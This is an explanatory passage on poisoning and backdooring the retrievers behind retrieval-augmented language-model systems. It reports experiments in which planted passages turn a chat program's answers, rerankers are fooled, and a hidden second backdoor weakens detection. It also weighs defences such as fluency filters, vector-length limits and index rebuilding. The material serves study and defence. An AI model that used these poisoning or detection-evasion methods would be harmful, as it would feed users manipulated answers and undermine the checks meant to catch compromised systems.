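A hostile passage in the top 20 may never reach the language model, which often receives only the first few results. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested a complete system by adding ten hostile passages to the text of the Harry Potter novels in an open-source chat program. The program retrieved three passages per question. At least one was hostile for 65% of the 20 questions, and the answer turned against Harry Potter for 35%. The same negative text without the optimised wording was retrieved for 5% of questions and changed no answers. Twenty questions are too few for a precise estimate, but the test shows that a hostile passage can be retrieved without changing the answer.

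Dai and colleagues measured the second hurdle using earlier attacks that poison only the collection. The attacks' average success rate fell from 82.3% to 22.3% when the system's instructions told the language model to check the passages or use its own knowledge. The test used Contriever as the retriever, so the poisoned passages were probably easier to get retrieved than they would be with other retrievers.

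Rerankers don't reliably stop hostile documents either. In *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval*, Li, Eustratiadis, Lupart and Kanoulas (2025) wrote nonsensical documents to fool one retriever, SimLM, and then ranked them with other models. SimLM's own reranker was easier to fool than DPR, while RankLLaMA, which is built on a large language model, was relatively robust. An attack counted as successful if the hostile document ranked above at least one relevant one, so it might still have been far down the list.

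### Defences and their costs

Zhong and colleagues' hostile passages were gibberish, and a filter using GPT-2 could separate them from Wikipedia text almost perfectly. But attackers can write more fluent passages, as they can with poisoned training text. Ben-Tov and Sharif made versions that kept most of their success when such a filter was applied. On one test set, the documents by Li, Lupart and colleagues had an average perplexity of 189, compared with 6,033 for the older method.

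Limiting the length of passage vectors attacks the problem more directly. The system shortens any vector longer than a chosen limit and keeps its direction. With a limit of 1, passage D in the example becomes (0.8, 0.6), and its score falls from 2.0 to 0.8, below A's. Zhong and colleagues tested this on Contriever with 50 hostile passages:

| Longest vector allowed | Retrieval accuracy without attack (%) | Attack success (%) |
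|---|---:|---:|
| No limit | 56.7 | 99.4 |
| 2.25 | 52.4 | 7.2 |
| 1.75 | 53.4 | 0.6 |
| Direction only | 49.8 | 0.0 |

The limit of 1.75 lowers accuracy on ordinary searches by 3.3 points, whether or not there is an attack. The hostile passages were also not designed to evade it. Passages that Ben-Tov and Sharif designed to pass a similar length check on Contriever-ms still reached the top ten for 9.6% of questions. That is far below their success without the check, so length is a more useful signal than fluency for this retriever. A length check does not protect retrievers that already ignore length.

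Training a retriever on hostile examples has helped only a little so far. Li, Lupart and colleagues fine-tuned SimLM with 7,000 of their documents as examples of wrong results, which reduced attack success by a relative average of 7.9% and left search quality about the same. Telling the language model to check its sources takes almost no work to set up, but a model that relies on its own knowledge may also reject correct passages about recent events.

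None of these measures repairs a backdoored retriever. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned one on 27,500 clean examples for up to 30 passes, and the best F1 on triggered HotpotQA questions was 25.46, compared with 25.62 before. Removing the smallest 30% of weights before fine-tuning made no real difference. They also found that an attacker can make the backdoor harder to detect by adding a second, weaker one and removing it before publishing the model. With the Spectral Signatures detection method, the separation between triggered and ordinary questions then fell from 46.5 to 29.3, on a scale where 0 is no separation and 50 is perfect. The test set contained only 30 triggered questions, and Xu and colleagues had adapted the detectors themselves, so specialists in detection might do better.

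### Replacing a compromised retriever

The owner of a poisoned collection can delete the hostile passages and their vectors without changing the rest of the index, but finding those passages is difficult. Switching to an unrelated retriever should also make most of them harmless, because they transfer poorly, although the attacker can then write new ones.

If the retriever is compromised, the owner has to replace it and embed the whole collection again, because vectors from different models aren't comparable. A new retriever might give the query in the example the vector (0, 1). Searching the old index with that vector would return the irrelevant passage C, even though nothing is wrong with the query or the new retriever. Xu and colleagues built a new index for each retriever in their repair experiments, although the retrievers were all modified versions of the same one.

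The time and storage needed to rebuild an index depend on the size of the collection. An index of 8.8 million passages with 768 numbers each takes up about 27 gigabytes at four bytes per number. A machine that embeds 1,000 passages a second would rebuild it in about two and a half hours, but would need more than 11 days for a billion passages. The owner also needs the original text, because the old vectors can't be converted with confidence, and may have to rely on keyword search during the rebuild.

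Other programs may have stored the old vectors too. A classifier trained on them needs retraining, and a rule that treats two documents as duplicates above a certain similarity needs a new threshold. Answers that the system wrote from bad search results stay wrong until someone finds and corrects them.
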